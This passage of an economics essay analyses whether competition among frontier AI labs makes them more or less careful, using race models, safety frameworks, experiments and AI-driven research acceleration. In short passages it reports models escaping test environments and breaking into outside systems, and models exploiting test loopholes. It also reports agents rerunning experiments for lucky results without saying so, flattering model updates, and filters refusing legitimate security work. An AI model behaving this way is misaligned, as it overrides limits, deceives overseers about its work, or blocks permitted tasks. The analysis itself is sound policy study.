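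But this calculation holds the total danger fixed when labs are added at the same speed. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, the pressure on each one peaks at three labs and then falls, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The total danger still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five labs, because more labs are contributing to it.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that adding players beyond two makes them less reckless, the opposite of the AGI model's result. Players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown limit. The serious danger appears as soon as there are two players, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Polborn also co-wrote the AGI model, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. In the AGI model, more firms divide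 a fixed pool of resources and shift it toward speed, while in Polborn's earlier model they all respond to a shared limit.

For real labs, going from one leader to two probably matters more than going from four to five. About three labs are already at the frontier, and if two of them merged, they would still have a rival. A single leader would not face this kind of pressure, but it could charge customers more, and none of these models includes that loss to customers.

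It is also unclear whether one careful lab makes the others more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, a small slowdown by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. Even when one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the others only go from 50 to 35 percent, and the danger falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule. A voluntary accord that checks safety but lets each lab set its own speed doesn't remove the pressure to go fast.

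### What does a firm have to lose?

The best argument that market-share competition encourages care comes from banking. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley asked why American banks had become riskier. Deposit insurance let them take risks, since depositors had little reason to leave a risky bank. But for decades, limits on competition had made a bank's license valuable, and the owners would lose it if the bank failed. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced this value, and with it the reason to be careful. Banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default.

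Suppose a shortcut would earn a firm an extra $10 billion but has a 5 percent chance of destroying the firm. If the firm's future profits are worth $100 billion, the shortcut costs $5 billion on average and is worth taking. If they are worth $300 billion, it costs $15 billion on average, which is more than it earns.

This changes if the gain from the shortcut grows with the firm. Suppose the shortcut raises a lab's profits by 10 percent by attracting more customers. For a lab worth $100 billion, it brings in $10 billion and costs $5 billion. For a lab worth $300 billion, it brings in $30 billion and costs $15 billion, so both labs take it. This is why the stopping condition contains only the growth rate of profit and not its size. Becoming richer doesn't make a lab more careful if all its income depends on staying ahead.

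Income that rivals can't take is different. If part of each firm's income is secure, the highest hazard that two level firms tolerate in a market of fixed size becomes

κ/2 × the fraction of their income that is contested

With κ at 0.90, firms that have to compete for all of their income tolerate a 45 percent annual risk of disaster. If half of their income is secure, they tolerate 22.5 percent, because a better model wouldn't increase the secure half but a disaster would destroy it.

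Google's search business gives it more secure income than OpenAI has. This should make Google more careful about a catastrophe that would end its whole business, but not about an accident that would only damage Gemini. Switching costs also make a lab's income secure for a while, since existing customers can't easily leave. But they make new customers more valuable too, and in a young market this second effect may be stronger.

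Gan's results fit the same pattern. In the main case, the prize is worth three times as much as each lab's existing business, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. That chance falls to 49 percent if the prize is worth only as much as the business, and rises to 81 percent if it is worth nine times as much.

Thin margins make firms more reckless for a related reason. Suppose a better model would let a lab charge 50 cents more for a job. That would raise profit by 10 percent for a lab making $5 on each job and by 50 percent for a lab making $1. Because the second lab's proportional gain is five times as large, it will accept five times the risk.

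In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, firms with larger margins stop developing sooner. Better technology lowers the cost of production, which starts at 1, and the hazard is 50 percent a year. If the most any customer would pay is 5, the firms keep developing for a little over half a year. If it is 9, their margins are larger and they stop at once.

By this measure, today's labs have weak reasons to be careful. Anthropic roughly breaks even, and OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Their owners still have a great deal to lose because investors value both companies highly, but most of that value depends on the share of a future market that investors expect each to win. Rivals are competing for that income, so it gives owners much less reason to be careful than the steady profits of a bank with few competitors would. Large fixed debts can also make owners more willing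 to gamble.

Caution can also protect a bank, but it can't protect a lab from a catastrophe caused by someone else. If a lab is worth $300 billion and its rivals' haste creates a 20 percent chance that everything is lost, the lab's own caution protects a business worth only $240 billion on average. A lab therefore gains less from being careful when its rivals are more dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh call an extreme version of this "nothing left to lose". Suppose a dangerous technology goes on threatening the firms after they stop developing it. Stopping then avoids only the additional danger, and a firm stops when the growth rate of its profit falls to

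(yearly increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard)

With a discount rate of 5 percent and a hazard that rises by one percentage point a year, firms facing a current hazard of 5 percent stop when further development would raise their profits by less than 10 percent a year. If the current hazard is 15 percent, they stop only when the gain falls below 5 percent. A firm that could gain 7 percent a year would therefore stop at the lower hazard but continue at the higher one.

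Governments could increase what a firm has to lose by making it pay for the damage it causes. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a single firm should pay for its decisions to match the public interest. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of the firm's profit, it should pay a quarter of the total harm, because it receives only a quarter of the total benefit. But a quarter of a $10 trillion disaster is $2.5 trillion, more than any lab could pay. Liability can make firms careful about accidents they could survive, but it does much less to prevent the largest ones. Even with liability, competition would tempt each firm to release first.

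The comparison with banks works best for accidents that hurt mainly the lab responsible, such as a leak of customers' data or an agent that deletes a company's files. Most of the lost business is the lab's own, and it can prevent such accidents with its own precautions. A lab with a steady income has good reason to take those precautions, much more than a lab racing for one prize. But lock-in weakens this reason too, because customers who find it hard to switch to a better model also find it hard to leave after an accident.

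## Do customers reward safety, and how have labs behaved under competition?

A lab that could lose customers has good reason to prevent the accidents they care about, and which accidents they care about depends mostly on who gets hurt. An insurer suffers if its AI agent pays false claims, leaks medical records or deletes files it was told to leave alone. If a stranger uses the same model to write malware, the harm falls on someone else. If the lab loses control of a later model, the insurer shares the harm with millions of people who never bought anything. Buyer safety here means protecting the customer, and public safety means protecting everyone else.

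### Safety that buyers pay for

The insurer can test two agents on old claims before it signs a contract. If one makes 500 fewer mistakes a year than the other and each mistake costs $500, that agent is worth up to $250,000 more a year to the insurer. Competition for market share therefore rewards labs for reliability.

Buyers can't test data protection as easily, so they rely on auditors. Companies that buy software often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how the seller protects customers' data. American federal agencies have their own security program for cloud services, FedRAMP. Labs also give businesses better terms than individuals, as Anthropic did when it exempted businesses from its training on users' chats.

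Buyers can still reward a product that is bad for them if the harm feels pleasant at first. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is an example. By OpenAI's account, some expert testers thought the new version was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company released it.

### Why public safety sells badly

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of 300 million Americans $10,000, and one customer's move from a careless lab to a careful one would lower the chance of it by one in a billion. The move would be worth $3,000 to the country but only a thousandth of a cent to the customer, so even a tiny difference in price or quality would outweigh it. A lab's largest customers have far more influence, but even they would receive only a small part of the benefit.

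Protecting the public can also make the product worse for customers, because safeguards against misuse sometimes block legitimate work. If a lab's filters refuse 2 percent of the requests from a company that tests banks' computer security, and a rival's filters refuse none, the company has a reason to switch.

Buyers can't easily tell which lab is safer, either. A company that tries a model on 1,000 tasks will almost certainly notice a failure that happens once in 100 tasks, but it has only about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure that happens once in a million. Labs also struggle to judge the safety of their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognize that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it.

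The two kinds of safety overlap for agents. An agent that breaks into another company's systems harms a stranger, but the customer running it may be sued, and the same agent might ignore limits inside the customer's own network. I therefore expect buyers to care more about whether agents stay within their instructions than about misuse by strangers.

### Can disclosure and reputation help?

On a more hopeful view, buyers don't need to test for rare dangers because they can choose a lab they trust. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

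Economic theory gives this view some support. Suppose three labs have one, five and nine serious incidents a year. If none of them publishes its number, buyers assume that each has five, the average. The lab with one incident gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the other two average seven, so the lab with five publishes too, and buyers can infer that the remaining lab is the worst. Economists call this unraveling. It works only if buyers can check the numbers and all the labs look equally hard for incidents, because a lab that never looks for incidents has none to report and appears to be the safest.

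Labs have been disclosing more. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these efforts are voluntary. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the U.S. Commerce Department examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

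Buyers learn little from such reviews if the government keeps them private. In August the White House met the leading AI companies to settle how it would review frontier models but kept the resulting framework private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Smaller labs were unhappy about this. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates urged President Trump to publish the framework.

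Customers have switched labs over reputation at least once, when many Americans left ChatGPT for Claude because of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Anybody could follow that dispute without testing a model. But the Pentagon, a much larger buyer than any of those users, chose OpenAI.

### Did customers leave after the 2026 incidents?

Events in the summer of 2026 might have shown whether customers punish unsafe agents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

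Sales did not visibly suffer. Revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI grew by almost half in the third quarter, when many of these reports came out. Claude's share of chatbot web visits rose in October.

That is weak evidence that customers don't care, because fast growth can hide a lot of departures. At the start of the year, each of the two labs was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month. If a scandal doubled that rate for three months, a lab would lose about 22 percent of its customers instead of 12 percent, and new sales could easily cover the difference. Customers also had few obviously safer alternatives when three labs were reporting incidents at about the same time. A better test would compare the change in cancellations at a lab after a disclosure with the change over the same period at a lab that had nothing to disclose.

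Investors have been willing to back AI labs despite the dangers. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its own IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions." He seems to have expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

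### How much time do labs spend on testing?

Some evidence suggests that competition has shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for finding unforeseen dangers. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

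Labs have also taken costly precautions that few customers asked for. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Fear of regulation or lawsuits could explain these decisions as well as concern for the public could, but either way the labs did not simply release whatever would sell.

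### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

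Other labs have made similar reservations. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

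There is a reasonable case for these clauses, because a lab that withholds its model protects few people and loses sales if anyone can already get the same dangerous ability from a rival's model. But the clauses tie every lab's standards to those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective stops it from matching that competitor's standards, though it could still come close. Developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leaders on many skills, so a rival with weaker safeguards will often appear soon. The leaders' safeguards may then mainly give others a few months to prepare.

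### What people do in a race game

Matching a careless rival also seems to come naturally to people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants online, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned income in each round:

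| A player's choice | Income if the rival plays Safe | Income if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

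The researchers had announced two predictions in advance, and neither held. People were about as likely to play Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and those who took more risk in a separate gambling test were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In an even race, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Being behind mattered too, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out each player's first move. For players who had just played Unsafe, a lead did not lower the odds in the same way.

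These patterns come from analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. The researchers also kept the prize and the number of rivals fixed, so the experiment can't show whether more competition makes people more reckless. A setback could hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment also leaves out the danger to the public.

The game is much closer to a race for one prize than to a market. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 9 in income and half of the prize, for a total of 59. A player who plays Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is about 99.

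If the players instead divide the prize in proportion to their progress, the same half step raises the player's share from 50 to about 51. The single shortcut is then worth about 56, less than the 59 from staying Safe. We would learn much more about competition for market share from an experiment that compared these two ways of dividing the prize.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Each model produced 60 sequences of play.

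| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Each model mostly used a few patterns of play, while people used all eleven that the researchers identified. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the eleven patterns.

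The researchers also ran 180 races among three to five copies of OpenAI's models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 percent of its turns when leading and 33 percent when last, which resembles a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the figures were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Adding players did not make the models steadily more or less careful.

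A model can also choose without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the average payoff of a choice 17 percent of the time. When they described the same game with a different story, its choices changed by up to 34 percentage points. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about what a lab's executives would do. The human results are better evidence, though a lab has boards, lawyers and customers that a person playing alone for a small payment does not.

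### Calls to slow down together

If each lab's caution depends on its rivals' caution, the natural remedy is for all of them to slow down at once. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees at several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

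Their quick agreement fits models in which every firm would prefer a joint slowdown but none wants to slow down first. But firms can voice support publicly without slowing down, and a slower race would give the leading firms more time to earn money from their existing models.

Amodei knew that antitrust law might stand in the way and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

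The White House instead got the companies to promise to police themselves. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
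2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Gan predicts it will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. The audits could catch careless work inside a lab, but the results go to the lab's own board, so customers can compare labs only if the labs publish them.

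### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the labs illegally agreed to slow down, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

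The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down by itself. Huamani reports their argument that a competitive market lets labs act responsibly, and that a joint slowdown would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." Their lead lawyer also warned against leaving safety to private agreements among powerful, profit-seeking companies. Their argument relies on the hopeful view of reputation, that customers will reward a lab that chooses to be careful.

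To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the labs made an agreement, not just that four executives publicly supported the same idea. American courts are much harder on rivals who agree to limit output than on rivals who set common technical standards. The accord's regular meetings on safety standards therefore probably carry less legal risk than a promise to train models more slowly.

If the plaintiffs are right, the law lets labs slow down only independently, and a lab that slows down alone loses the most customers and does the least to reduce the danger. The plaintiffs accept that the labs may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A rule that bound every lab would remove the fear of losing customers to a faster rival, but it would need support from the government, which has so far preferred voluntary promises.

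## Could self-improving AI turn the market back into a race for one prize?

A lab that is a few months behind can still sell its models and win customers back. The main objection to calling this a lasting fight for market share is that rivals may fall further behind, because AI has begun to do the research that produces better AI.

A lab with better in-house models writes code and runs experiments faster, so its next model arrives sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Unlike a data flywheel, it needs no customers, so a lab could pull ahead even while losing market share. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Korinek and Vipra think it would create a large monopoly.

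The loop speeds up progress only if research speed grows faster than the work each new model needs. Suppose one model takes 12 months to build, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each successor needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

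For the loop to turn the market into a prize race, four things have to be true:

1. AI does most of the research, including deciding what to try.
2. Each gain speeds up the next by more than the work gets harder.
3. The lab keeps its gains private.
4. Rivals can't match them before the leader is out of reach.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day the company's researchers worked.

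Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit, since its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Much of the work left to people is judgment. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

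*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of the whole research process. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to improve a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for its slower training. It seems to have relied on older techniques.

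Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by luck. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol didn't mention it at all. People therefore have to check such work closely, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

This was a single test that compared models with only one human method, but other tests also suggest that models do best when a computer can score the result. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents achieved 97 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 23 percent for two people working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

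The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and none found a fundamentally new method. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

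Models are getting better at some kinds of judgment. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The test did not cover choosing which problems to study.

Anthropic also had models suggest a next step at points where its researchers had chosen poorly. A second model, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestions of Anthropic's best model above the researchers' choices 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

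AI therefore carries out much of the research and has begun to choose experiments well, but people still choose the problems. Self-improvement could continue even so, because Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, with major new ideas arriving years apart.

### Do the gains compound?

After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR staff concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR used models from all developers, its estimate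 was 1.4 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's contribution at less than half. He uses a formula in which

software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much labor makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast. A lab whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more chips, and Tadepalli credits those chips with much of the gain.

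The gains compound only if better models keep increasing the speed, so a single doubling doesn't show compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If the acceleration compounds, her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year.

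Arbel and Tokson expect the gains to shrink instead. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that models improve slowly as labs add computing power. They think the final limits will be chips, industrial capacity and electricity, and that America's competitors may be better placed to provide some of these. Anthropic also lists chips and energy among the things that could stall progress, though it considers a stall unlikely.

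Their argument about physical limits is stronger than the one about diminishing returns, because nobody yet knows how quickly research gets harder when AI does more of it. But a chip shortage could help the leading lab even while it slows the self-improvement loop for everyone. The lab with the most money can buy the most chips, and a lab that is ahead usually finds it easier to raise money.

Narayanan and Kapur call a sudden leap that reshapes the market "highly implausible" and without historical precedent, but they leave the full argument to a longer paper. Their essay makes the more practical point that many investors and policymakers can't count on such a leap and have to plan for a world without one. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the leap won't happen.

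### Can a leader keep its gains to itself?

Labs now guard their methods closely. The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Labs can also use a model before they sell it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Ideas still leak, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning model to DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up as soon as their own systems can improve themselves. But knowing an idea doesn't guarantee that a lab can use it. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper describing the human method, and none matched its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of that method.

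The leading labs' scores are better evidence that nobody has pulled away. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. If Anthropic alone were getting faster, it should have been well ahead by then. AI is probably speeding up research at several labs at once. The Decoder reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model on its own.

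If rivals are all speeding up, a lead may stay the same length in months while the gap in ability grows, because the leader achieves more in each successive month. In Gan's scenario, half of the AI progress comes in the last 3 of 18 months, so a rival following the same path three months behind is only halfway when the leader finishes.

Even if Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon reach the same point, the leader could still win most of the market in the meantime. That would depend on whether it could use those three months to lock in customers, buy up scarce chips or block its rivals.

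Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring labs to share research results and to give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Sharing could also make labs more careful. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs would take longer to share and would keep some findings private. Sharing could also help careless developers build dangerous models.

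### How a small chance of a prize changes behavior

Labs may hurry even if they think a decisive lead is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a prize worth $10 trillion exists. Both figures are invented. Three labs are level, and a lead raises a lab's chance of winning according to Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 a month. With a one-month lead, that chance is

e^0.075 / (e^0.075 + 2) ≈ 35.0 percent

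instead of 33.3 percent. The extra 1.7 points are worth

0.017 × 0.05 × $10 trillion ≈ $8 billion

on average. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month, so a month's lead in a race that probably doesn't exist is worth more than everything a leading lab sells in a month.

The same lead is worth much less in the ordinary market. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $9 billion a month, and 1.7 percent of that is about $150 million, or about $1.8 billion if the lab kept those extra customers for a year. The two motives would be equal if the chance that the prize exists were just over 1 percent.

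The example probably overstates the prize's importance, because Gan's figure of 0.075 assumes that labs are racing hard. Rivals may also close today's gap long before anyone wins. If only a tenth of the lead remained by then, the month would be worth about $830 million, still over five times the monthly gain from customers.

In this example, a lab worth $2 trillion would lose $8 billion on average if hurrying added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed it. Hurrying would be worthwhile for the lab at any smaller added risk, even though its rivals and the public would bear most of the harm.

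As in Han and colleagues' model, firms can therefore behave as if they were racing for a prize while selling subscriptions and tokens in an ordinary market. Labs that don't believe in the prize are affected too, because a rival that does will release models sooner and may take their customers.

### Signs that the market is changing

The loop would show in the labs' technical leads and in how they use their models before it showed in market shares.

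| What to watch | Recent evidence | Sign of a shift toward a prize race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between leading labs | Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Epoch AI's index in October 2026 | One lab stays ahead through several generations and its lead grows in months |
| Copying a new kind of model | DeepSeek followed OpenAI's reasoning model in four months | Rivals take much longer, even when they know the approach works |
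| Inventing research methods | The best model achieved 15% of a human method's gain | Models regularly match or beat new human methods they have not seen |
| Access to the best models | Anthropic used Mythos Preview before releasing it | A lab keeps its best models for its own research for longer each time |
| Use of chips | Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales grew by almost half in a quarter | A lab turns away paying customers to free chips for research |

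The gap in months is the most useful of these, because a growing gap in scores could mean that every lab is moving faster. A lab turning away customers would also be a useful sign, since it would be giving up income today for something it expected to be worth more.

Outsiders may notice these changes late. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that faster progress becomes visible only after it produces a better model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Customers and competition authorities could not check this in the meantime.
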